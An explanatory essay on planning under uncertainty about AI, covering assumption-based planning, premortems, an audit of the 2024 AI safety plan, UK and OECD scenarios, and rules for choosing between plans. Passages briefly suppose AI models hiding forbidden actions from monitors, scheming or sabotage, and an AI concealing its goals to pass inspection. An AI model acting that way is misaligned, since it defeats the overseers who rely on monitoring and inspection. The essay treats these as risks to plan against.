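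When Dewar and colleagues applied these steps to a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight unstated. They then asked 16 experts at RAND, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should now be doing. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter. In a second round, the experts saw everyone's questions and chose ten again, and in a third, they ranked and explained their questions. Fourteen experts finished. The researchers matched the questions to the assumptions and chose four pairs to pursue. One pair matched the assumption that American long-range weapons would work with the question of whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons technology.

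Four is a manageable number, but another team might have chosen a different four. Dewar and colleagues had no systematic procedure for the matching and describe it as a creative process.

### Shaping and hedging

For each remaining assumption, planners choose a signpost, which is something observable that shows whether the assumption is holding. They also decide what to do about the assumption now. A shaping action makes it less likely to fail, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. In Dewar's example, someone needs an unreliable car to get to dinner. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, and asking whether a neighbour's car would be free is a hedging action.

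Shaping actions are easier to think of than hedging actions because they come from wanting the plan to succeed. To find hedging actions, planners have to suppose that an assumption has already failed and plan again for that world, which is the most laborious part of the method. Doing this for every combination of failures would be unmanageable, since M assumptions can fail in 2^M − 1 combinations (15 for four assumptions, 1,023 for ten). Dewar and colleagues therefore take the failures one at a time unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. Plans about AI may need more of these exceptions than the Army's did, because a single year of very fast progress could upset assumptions about timing, monitoring and politics together.

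Their best example of hedging is Royal Dutch Shell, from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning there. Shell was considering building a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field, off Norway. The case for it assumed that gas prices would stay as high as they had been for nearly ten years. European countries had an informal agreement to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union, and Shell's planners asked what would happen if relations improved and the limit ended. They wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union reformed its economy, opened to the West and sold cheap gas to Europe.

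Shell hedged by working harder to reduce the platform's cost. Unlike its competitors, it also refused to overinvest in new oil fields or pay premium prices for other oil companies. When oil prices collapsed, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

Dewar and colleagues also credit Shell with a shaping action. It began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell at a higher price even if oil became cheap. This was shaping if the assumption was that Shell could charge high prices for fuel, since the new petrol made that more likely. But the petrol did nothing to keep the price of oil up, so it was a hedge if the assumption was about the price of oil. The label matters less than whether the planner has prepared in case the assumption fails anyway.

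The Shell story is weak evidence for the method, because Schwartz chose a success and there is no count of the hedges Shell paid for but never needed.

Hedging can also undermine shaping. Dewar and colleagues compare it to meeting a wild animal, where standing your ground may prevent an attack but backing away to get a head start may provoke one. An AI company that announces what it will do if its rivals abandon a safety agreement may make them more likely to abandon it. Some hedges therefore have to be kept private or delayed until the shaping is visibly failing.

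### The key assumptions check

To apply the full method, the Army ran a three-round survey and a three-day workshop, among other things. Intelligence analysts use a shorter technique called the key assumptions check, which the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* teaches. According to the summary in *Key Assumptions Check*, analysts write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it. They list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold, and ask why each one must be true and whether it always is. They keep only the premises the conclusion needs and note what information would refute them. They don't replan for a world in which a premise has failed, which saves most of the work but leaves them without hedges against that failure.

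The standard example is the search for the Washington sniper in 2002. Investigators were looking for a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. Checking each of these assumptions separately would have shown that some were much weaker than others. For example, a credible witness had reported the van, but the Washington suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice. The check looks powerful here partly because the example was written with hindsight.

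A language model can draft the list. In 2025 Scott Roberts gave GPT-4 an intelligence report on North Korean IT workers and got back about 30 assumptions of varying quality. GPT-4 often listed a claim as an assumption even though the report gave evidence for it elsewhere, because Roberts had to feed in the text in pieces. Newer models can read a whole report at once, which should reduce this error. Someone still has to decide which of the listed assumptions the plan depends on.

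There is little evidence about how well a key assumptions check works. In their RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found in 2014 that no agency they looked at routinely measured whether structured techniques improved its analysis. Many analysts thought the techniques took too much time. Of 29 CIA assessments in the study, six openly used any structured technique and only one used a key assumptions check.

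### The premortem

In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the technique in *Performing a Project Premortem*, a 2007 article in the Harvard Business Review. The leader describes the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all. The leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout that draws on an earlier book by Klein, the US National Weather Service allows about an hour for the exercise.

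A premortem can bring out things that reading would not. Klein describes a military software project in which one member said nothing until the premortem, then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

More researchers have tested the premortem than the other two techniques, but Klein's article overstates the result it relies on. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify reasons for it "correctly" by 30%. *The premortem*, a review of the research, points out that participants in the 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington gave about 30% more reasons, and that the experiment did not assess their quality.

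Several later experiments show that premortems reduce confidence. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. According to the same review, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students evaluate a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, a large effect of 0.81 standard deviations. With another 43 students, they found no significant difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in groups.

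Lower confidence is useful to an overconfident planner, but it does not make the plan better. Two studies also looked at results. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop compared premortems with brainstorming among 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Expert judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. These teams were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that planners had missed in the real project behind the exercise. This is the best evidence for the technique, although it comes from only about 20 teams.

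Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, studied 52 Army cadets who worked in teams on six timed field exercises. Teams using the premortem committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach than teams using the standard military procedure, without taking longer. Peabody's other comparisons were less clear. Among 72 people evaluating an engineering plan, the premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than asking for the worst case. With 82 people and a more complex plan, it produced more reasons.

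*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the largest and most discouraging set of experiments, in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so the finding may not carry over to a team discussing a plan. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tested a related technique in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, and failed to replicate an earlier finding that students became less overconfident after listing reasons why they might do poorly in an exam.

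Together, the experiments support using a premortem to find possible causes of failure, but not relying on it to make anyone act on them. A planner can rewrite each cause as an assumption and check whether it is load-bearing and vulnerable. For example, "the regulator could not hire engineers" becomes "the regulator will be able to hire engineers at civil service pay". Given Gandhi's result, it also seems wise to ask separately for causes the group could prevent.

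### Auditing the AI safety plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?*, a three-part series posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, reconstructed the plan that many people in AI safety were following in mid-2024. Its author had helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to stop development if tests show dangerous capabilities they cannot handle safely.

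The plan was to buy time, mainly through these voluntary promises and agreed red lines. During that time, people would use AI systems that were powerful, but not too powerful, to do useful research, then turn that research into technical and political solutions to the dangers of superintelligence. In practice, the community invested heavily in Anthropic, tests of dangerous capabilities, methods for aligning and controlling existing models, and exploratory work, such as interpretability, that AI might later take over.

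The series lists four key assumptions. Its account of what went right and wrong points to at least three more that the plan needed. The table gives all seven. The April findings come from *Have we already lost?*, and the later ones from METR, the AI Futures Project, Lindsey and Kahn. The last two columns apply Dewar's tests with hindsight.

| Assumption | What had happened by late 2026 | Did the plan rest on it? | What could have shown it failing |
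|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can halt AI soon, but companies will make and keep promises to pause if it becomes dangerous | Failing by April: most companies' policies were weaker than the original proposal, and Anthropic had loosened its own | Yes, for buying time | Policies with no stated condition for stopping |
| People cannot solve alignment in time without help from AI | Holding in April: ambitious research had not paid off in a big way | Partly: if it were false, the plan would be wasteful but could still work | A theoretical breakthrough that worked on leading models |
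| Imperfect control methods are enough to get useful work from fairly weak AI | Holding in April; by December AI was speeding up research considerably but was getting harder to monitor | Yes | Models hiding forbidden actions, or solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning |
| People can specify the safety problems well enough for AI to work on them | Unsettled; this part of the plan had received the least work | Yes | Failed attempts to hand a real safety problem to AI |
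| *Unstated:* a company that cares about safety can stay at the front | Holding: Anthropic's best models rivalled OpenAI's by April, and it has since contracted for far more computing power | Yes | Anthropic's models falling further behind |
| *Unstated:* the US government will support safety policy, or at least tolerate it | Failed by April: the new administration had opposed or revoked many earlier measures | Yes, for policy | The election of November 2024 |
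| *Unstated:* there is enough time for every step | Weakening: by November the AI Futures Project's forecast dates had moved much closer | Yes | AI completing longer tasks sooner than the plan allowed for |

The government's attitude is the clearest case of an avoidable surprise. Everyone in mid-2024 knew when the election was and that either party could win, so the assumption was plainly vulnerable. A group that had written it down could have spent the summer working out what to do if it proved wrong. The author attributes some of the governance failures to personal naivety.

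The assumption about voluntary promises had a hedge. If companies would not pause together, a careful company could get many months ahead and spend that lead on safety, though this was a less attractive option. But a hedge is weaker when it relies on the same organisation as the original plan, and both the promises and the lead depended heavily on Anthropic, which pioneered the promises and was the company meant to win the lead.

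The plan may also be nearer to its critical stage than its supporters expected. Control methods had to work only up to models that could multiply research productivity by two or three. The 1.7-fold speed-up estimated for Anthropic is a slightly different measure, but it is similar enough to suggest that the methods are approaching the range they were meant for. The plan depended most on faster safety research, but the estimate is for research that makes AI more capable and does not establish that safety research has sped up as much.

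The series *Have we already lost?* argues that we have not. Its reasons are that almost nobody wants to die because of misaligned AI, the American public is very sceptical of AI, and most of the government institutes and company teams working on safety have survived. Fast progress has made the dangers easier to see, and European governments seem readier to oppose Washington if they become convinced of them. Since 2024, Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI and improvised alignment methods have kept working in more capable models, both of which were better than expected. As of April, the author had seen no deliberate sabotage of work inside AI companies, and thought that OpenAI's models, at least, still wrote out their reasoning fairly honestly.

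One commenter objected that Kokotajlo had predicted the lack of scheming so far for models at this level, so it was little reassurance about later models. Another thought that ordinary voters' dislike of AI might lead to laws that do nothing about extinction. The incidents and monitoring problems that Lindsey described in December have also weakened the argument about alignment.

One commenter raised a more basic objection about whose plan this was, calling it "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and saying that others in the field had worked to keep different plans going. Those plans rest on different assumptions. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of the risk of extinction, so the main job is to tell them. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal from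 the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to jointly control the supply of new chips and keep all advanced chips in data centres that both can audit. That proposal would be pointless if the 2024 planners were right that nobody can stop AI development for long.

The objection limits the audit to one influential group. A community is also hard to audit because it has no leadership to approve a plan and no document to check. The series is one person's quick reconstruction, made two years later, and people tend to remember the assumptions that failed.

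### How the exercise goes wrong

A list of assumptions can be too long to use. Dewar and colleagues set no limit but are sure that 2,000 is too many. They shorten the list by dropping the assumptions with the lowest risk, roughly defined as importance multiplied by the chance of failure. They advise planners to do this late and reluctantly, with the organisation's leaders involved, because an early cut would probably have removed the disappearance of the Soviet threat. They also suggest leaving some assumptions for the next planning cycle. That suited an Army looking 30 years ahead, but it is riskier for an AI plan whose assumptions may fail before the next cycle begins.

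Some assumptions are too vague to be proved wrong. "There will be political will for safety commitments" can't fail, because a supporter can always find some political will somewhere. The planners of 2024 could have written, for example, that in January 2026 at least three of the five leading companies would have a published condition for stopping development, and that none would have weakened it. Anyone could have checked that when the date came. Splitting compound assumptions also helps. The 2024 plan combined a claim that nobody could halt AI with a claim that companies would keep their promises, and evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

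The hardest assumptions to list are those that the leadership favours. Dewar and colleagues distinguish assumptions that nobody has noticed from those that people have noticed and suppressed. Their example of a suppressed assumption is the one in the Army's own planning documents that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. Success can also make assumptions hard to list. In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished considering it.

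People in AI safety face this problem with Anthropic. *Have we already lost?* estimates that the company now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and warns that the desire for profit or status could distort its thinking. Commenters called the estimate exaggerated, especially for policy work, though one found it plausible for technical research. Even if the true share is smaller, many of the people best able to question whether Anthropic will use its position well have a salary or grant that depends on the company. A premortem in which people write their reasons separately may help, as may a reviewer from outside the field. Dewar and colleagues accept that an organisation may want to keep such an assumption off its official list, but recommend reviewing it from time to time, in private if necessary.

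## Building a set of futures to test the plan against

A list of assumptions shows where a plan could go wrong, but assumptions often fail together. If AI progress slowed sharply, for example, investors might withdraw, prices might fall and Chinese companies might catch up, all within two years. Planners therefore write several scenarios to test the plan against. Each scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future and is not meant as a prediction.

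### How the British government made its first set

In 2023, the Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, using a method explained in its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). Staff listed 27 factors that were both important and uncertain, then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They treated some other trends as nearly certain, such as a few large companies staying at or near the front, and included them as background in every scenario.

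For each critical uncertainty they wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes. For capability, the low outcome was AI that responds when asked and works under human oversight, and the high outcome was AI that can act without human input, set its own goals and improve itself. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2^5 = 32 combinations. The staff compared every outcome with every other and struck out combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The staff wrote full narratives only after the vote, restoring the detail that the two-way split had removed.

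The elimination step is risky because one wrong judgement can remove a quarter of the possible futures. If the staff decide that two outcomes can't occur together, they remove eight of the 32 combinations, since the other three uncertainties can still turn out in 2^3 ways. More than 70 experts contributed, but the office worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and warned that it might have missed some evidence and perspectives.

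### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of futures because so much had changed since 2023. AI could complete far longer tasks, and the largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending. ChatGPT's weekly users had grown from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that it could train a strong model cheaply, and the American government had shifted its priority from safety to growth.

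The office kept its main uncertainties but rewrote all the evidence behind them. It also separated job losses from adoption, since people may use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. That made six uncertainties, which the office now scores from 1 to 5. A high score for access means many developers compete and good models are cheap or free to download. A high score for security means AI stays under control and misuse is limited.

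| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

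The lowest score for capability now describes much better AI than it did in 2023. The AI of 2030 struggles with complex reasoning in the 2023 scenario AI Disappoints, but writes nearly all code in the new scenario Slow Burn. The other large change is the addition of Augmented Growth, a mostly favourable future of the kind the office deliberately left out in 2023. To make room for it, the office merged two old scenarios about AI slipping out of control into Take-Off.

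The scores also show which futures are missing. The only scenario with very high capability has the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so planners can't use the set to test a plan against AI that advances very fast while governments cooperate. None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with little use of it either, though the office accepts that this could happen if law or public opposition held AI back.

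The AI inspectorate due to open in January 2030 illustrates how such a test works. In Slow Burn, it could work much as its designers intended. In Augmented Growth, shared international standards would help it, though inspectors would struggle to confirm that other countries complied. In Open Frontier, it would have to deal with many developers in many countries, and with models that anyone can download and alter. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users and Britain has little bargaining power. In Take-Off, a partnership between the American government and its leading companies controls the best systems, and an AI that conceals its goals might pass inspection anyway. In three of the five futures, the inspectorate's main difficulty is getting access to models developed abroad, so the ministry should probably work on that before it recruits more inspectors.

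Departments can also adapt the set. The Department of Health and Social Care used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed high capability because it thought the question for health care was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That assumption is sensible for capability, but all three futures score 4 or 5 for adoption, and the department dropped the only future that scores 1. A hospital plan that counts on savings from AI could fail because of liability rules, old computer systems or reluctant patients, however good the AI is. The department may have covered some of this separately, since it examined how deeply the health system might adopt AI.

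### Two other ways to divide the future

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four futures that differ mainly in how fast the best AI systems improve. Each has a historical precedent: airliner speeds rose until about 1960 and then stopped rising, discoveries of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and DNA sequencing became cheaper at an accelerating rate.

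The paper also extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, starting from 137 minutes and doubling every seven months.

| Trajectory | Rule | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Growth stops at twice the starting length | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 24 days |
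| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | Over a month |

In the third row, eight doublings over 56 months turn 137 minutes into 35,072 minutes (137 × 2^8), or 24 days. These appear to be 24-hour days, since the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes. At 40 working hours a week, that is more than 14 weeks of work.

Small changes to the rules can shift the dates by years. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% in the last row relatively arbitrary. AI would reach the Accelerates level in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, and in 2034 if each took 3% less. They also describe eight variants in which some abilities improve faster or slower than others. In one, AI becomes much better at coding and mathematics but cannot apply that skill to other work.

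In *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman used three yes-or-no questions to define eight possible futures: whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether it is easy to catch up with the leader, and whether China is racing to the front. Readers can see exactly how the futures differ, and nobody has to vote on which ones to drop. But none of the questions concerns jobs, public opposition or whether people can keep AI under control, so the futures are more useful for planning American foreign policy than they would be for a labour ministry.

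### How many futures to use

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, also has five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them partly because they were different enough to provoke discussion. Four to eight scenarios seems to be the usual range, but the right number depends on the plan. If a plan depends only on whether China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds provide only two different tests, each repeated four times.

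The list of vulnerable, load-bearing assumptions is a better guide. Each assumption should hold in at least one future and fail in at least one other. A very good future and a very bad one would meet that condition, but if the plan failed in the bad one, nobody could tell which assumption was responsible. Four or five futures, each with a different combination of failed assumptions, can separate the causes and are few enough for a group to discuss in a day or two.

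A general-purpose set of futures is unlikely to meet the condition for every plan. The 2026 scenarios are deliberately broad, and the Government Office for Science encourages departments to write more specific versions by asking what each scenario would mean for their own area.

### Whether to attach probabilities

The British office puts the likelihood of its scenarios outside the scope of its work. Hobbs and colleagues also assign no probabilities, although they report that the experts they consulted mostly expected something between the Slows and Continues scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to choose a base case, meaning the world they think most likely, and to revise the odds as evidence arrives.

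This disagreement comes partly from how the scenarios were made. Each of Sullivan and Feldman's questions has a yes or no answer, so exactly one of their eight worlds will turn out to be right, and the odds can add up to 100%. The British scenarios overlap, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of several, or to begin as one and turn into another. Asking for the probability of Slow Burn makes little sense until someone decides which of its many details have to come true.

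Even where odds make sense, a base case can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of superintelligence is 30%, the chance that catching up is easy is 60%, and the chance that China is racing is 70%. If the three are independent, the likeliest world has no superintelligence, easy catching up and a racing China. Its probability is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294

As with the presidential terms in Kokotajlo's forecast, the most likely case, or base case, is more likely to be wrong than right. It can also change suddenly. If news raised the chance of superintelligence to 60%, the base case would switch to one particular world with superintelligence, with a probability of only 25%. The three questions are probably not independent, since China has more reason to race if it can catch up easily. Without independence, a planner needs seven separate probabilities to describe the eight worlds,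 and it is hard to agree on even three.

But choosing a plan still depends on odds. If a plan works in four scenarios and fails in the fifth, Take-Off, whether to accept it depends on how likely Take-Off is and how bad the failure would be. Someone who just counts the successes is in effect giving each scenario a 20% chance. It seems best to write and test the scenarios without odds, so that nobody dismisses the unlikely ones before finding out how they would affect the plan. The planners can discuss rough odds afterwards, when they have to choose.

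### Leaving out one's own policy

The British scenarios contain no new policy from the British government. If a scenario already included a successful AI safety law, a ministry could not use it to test whether the law was worth passing. Leaving new policy out also lets many departments use the same scenarios.

The rule makes the scenarios less realistic, and GO-Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. In 2023 the rule also made every scenario unpleasant, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action. When the office showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, their favourite was "AI Disappoints", and facilitators had to keep reminding them that the futures were gloomy by design.

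Augmented Growth makes the 2026 set more balanced, but in that future allied countries agree on safety standards without any new policy from Britain. A minister could conclude that Britain need not work for such standards, when the agreement might depend on that work.

The rule suits planners with little influence over the events in their scenarios. Britain cannot do much to change how fast American companies improve their models, but the American government, Anthropic and OpenAI can do a great deal. In Sullivan and Feldman's worlds, how easily China can catch up depends partly on how tightly the United States controls chips and protects its companies' secrets. American planners who treat China's ability to catch up as fixed will overlook their option to influence it. For anything the planner can influence but not decide, the safest course is to test the plan twice, once assuming the effort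 succeeds and once assuming it fails.

### The slow futures as of December 2026

The set needs a future in which AI progresses slowly, because a plan that relies on AI can fail if AI improves less than expected. That future has to start from the present, and several published slow futures now have outdated starting points.

AI Disappoints is the scenario that events have most clearly contradicted. Its turning point is a collapse in AI investment in 2025, followed by a brief financial crisis. Outside funding for AI companies instead rose by more than 200% that year, according to the Government Office for Science. The scenario also has AI still struggling with multi-step tasks in 2030. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an account of METR's latest measurements, reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working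 week. The scenario has been more accurate about slow adoption. In 2026 only about one British firm in four used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

The OECD's Progress Stalls trajectory, published in February 2026, allows 4 hours for 2030. That figure was out of date almost as soon as it was published. Claude Opus 4.6 had a reading of 12 hours that same month. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that reading, and even the bottom of that range is above the 2030 figure.

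It is less clear whether AI has already passed the Progress Slows figure for mid-2030, which is 2 days, or 48 hours. The current estimate is a working week, or about 40 hours. At the doubling time Faisal gives, 3.6 months, AI would pass 48 hours in about a month. But ErnestScribbler's margin of error is a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, and AI may already have passed 48 hours or still be some way below it. Even at 17 hours, AI would be well past the Stalls figure.

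Even the OECD's fastest trajectory was too slow for 2026. The paper's rules, applied from October 2025, give a task length in December 2026 of about 8 hours if progress slowed, 9 if it continued and 10 if it accelerated. The latest measurement is about four times the highest of these, though some of the difference may be due to the longer tasks METR added to its test in November.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier are harder to refute because progress in both slows only after 2028, but that date no longer fits the abilities they describe. In 2030, their AI handles software tasks that would take an experienced person days, which is roughly what AI can do now. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2028, it would reach about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Even with the OECD's seven-month doubling time, it would reach about 475 hours, or 12 working weeks.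 Progress would have to slow almost immediately for AI to still be limited to tasks that take days in 2030. A department that uses either scenario should start the slowdown in 2027 instead or make the AI of 2030 more capable.

These measurements mostly concern work that a computer can check. In the slow scenarios, skilled people also remain better than AI at open-ended work, such as setting goals and making sensitive judgements, and the evidence for this is more favourable. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, two kinds of task are weak evidence for a claim about judgement in general, and the gap could close well before 2030.

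The slow future most worth testing now is therefore one in which AI does weeks or months of checkable work without help, but people still have to decide what is worth doing and most organisations are slow to adopt it. A complete stall is also still possible, but it would start from today's level. Reapplying the OECD's rule puts the plateau in task length at about 80 hours, not 4.

In Take-Off, at the fast end of the British set, AI surpasses human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. A planner who takes the AI Futures Project's November forecast seriously also needs a version that begins in 2027, before the hiring in many current plans is complete.

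### Whether AI is too complicated for scenarios

Many of the technologies that matter for AI's future affect one another. Cheaper chips change who can train models, which affects how many models people can download and how criminals and armies use them. Advances in robotics or biology could alter all of this again. GO-Science began with 27 factors, which would give 2^27, or about 134 million, combinations even if each had only two outcomes. Five scenarios cover almost none of these, so using scenarios to plan for AI may seem hopeless.

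Planners use scenarios to find out how a plan could fail, not to forecast, so that objection isn't decisive. Very different futures can make a plan fail in the same way. The inspectorate lacks access to the models whether they come from dozens of developers, two American companies or a partnership with the American government. A ministry that solves this problem for one of these futures has partly solved it for the others, and for many futures that nobody has described.

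Scenarios test a plan only against failures that someone has thought of. An unexpected combination of events could still ruin a plan that does well in five scenarios. The Government Office for Science suggests adding shocks to each scenario: a policy that everyone expected to work fails, a trend that everyone expected to continue stops, or something nobody expected happens. Planners with a numerical model can use Robust Decision Making to test the plan in thousands of combinations of events.

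## Choosing between plans when the odds are disputed

After planners test several plans against several futures, they have a table of results but still have to choose a plan. If they agreed on the odds of each future, they could weight each plan's results by those odds and compare the totals. Planners who disagree about AI timelines need another rule, or at least a way to see how much their disagreement affects the choice.

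Suppose an AI safety institute is choosing a three-year plan. Sprint puts all staff on work that could help with existing models within months. Build spends the three years training researchers who will do their best work later. Split divides the staff between the two. Transformative AI could arrive during the plan (early arrival), in the five years after it (middle arrival), or any time after that (late arrival). The payoffs and all the institute's other figures in this section are illustrative.

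| Plan | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Build | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Split | 6 | 7 | 7 |

### Five rules for the same table

To calculate expected value, the institute needs odds. If it gives early arrival a chance of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each, the results are:

Sprint: 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4

Build: 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.2

Split: 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.8

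On these odds, the institute should choose Build.

The best-worst-case rule, also called maximin, needs no odds. The institute finds the lowest payoff in each row and chooses the plan whose lowest payoff is highest. The lowest payoffs are 2 for Sprint, 1 for Build and 6 for Split, so it should choose Split.

Minimax regret needs no odds either. Regret is the gap, in a given future, between what a plan achieves and what the best available plan would have achieved there. The best payoffs are 10 in the early future, 8 in the middle one and 12 in the late one. Subtracting each plan's payoff from these gives its regrets:

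| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Build | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Split | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The institute chooses the plan with the smallest of the largest regrets, which is again Split.

Satisficing means looking for a plan that is good enough. The institute sets a floor and counts the futures in which each plan reaches it. With a floor of 6, Sprint succeeds in one future, Build in two and Split in all three.

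Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts with a best estimate and a minimum requirement. The planner works out how wrong the estimate could be before each plan misses the requirement, then picks the plan that can tolerate the largest error. Suppose the institute starts from the odds above and requires an expected value of at least 6.5. Build earns 12 if arrival is late and 1 if it is early, so the most damaging error lowers its expected value by 0.11 for each percentage point of probability moved from late to early arrival. Split's best and worst results are 7 and 6, so its expected value falls by at most 0.01 per percentage point.

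tolerable error = (expected value − requirement) ÷ loss per unit of probability moved

Build: (8.2 − 6.5) ÷ 11 = 0.15

Split: (6.8 − 6.5) ÷ 1 = 0.30

Sprint misses the requirement even if the estimate is right. Split tolerates an error twice as large as Build does, so the institute should choose Split. But if the institute requires an expected value of 7, Split also misses the requirement even if the estimate is right, while Build still tolerates an error of 0.11. The choice therefore depends on the expected value the institute requires, which a board could dispute as much as the odds.

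The rules that favour Split all penalise a plan for doing badly in any scenario, and Split is the only plan that never does, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it. On the institute's own odds, Split's expected value is 1.4 lower than Build's, a reduction of 17%.

### Testing a carbon tax in 1,611 futures

Robust Decision Making extends this kind of comparison to far larger tables. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes an early example from 2000. David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether a government should reduce greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, subsidies for new energy technology, or both. They built a simulated economy whose members made their own decisions about energy. The uncertain inputs had too many combinations to run them all, so a search program selected 1,611 to represent them.

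Robalino and Lempert then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and held the rest at their averages. They measured each policy's regret in every resulting scenario. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the new technologies improved with scale or people learned about them by using them.

The researchers brought in probabilities only after that. They mapped which policy was better for each combination of the odds of severe climate damage and the odds of those effects of scale and learning. The combined policy was better when both odds were moderate or high. Two ministers with different forecasts could each find their own odds on such a map, and might discover that they agreed on policy.

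RAND's researchers define a robust strategy as one with small regret across a wide range of plausible futures. They measure regret as the shortfall from the best achievable result, either as a plain difference or as a share of that result. Sprint's largest regret is worse than Build's as a difference (10 against 9) but better as a share (10/12, or 83%, against 9/10, or 90%). Split's largest regret is the smallest on both measures. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on what counts as "small", so planners have to decide for themselves.

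### Whether robustness is a rival to expected value

The philosopher John Broome advises policymakers to make their best guess at the odds and use it to calculate expected value, even when the evidence doesn't settle the odds. Mogensen and Thorstad think the strongest motive for robustness is the worry that the best plan under that guess may be disastrous under other odds the evidence doesn't rule out. The institute has reason to worry about this, because Ord's interval implies only about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, while the AI Futures Project's forecast implies a much higher one.

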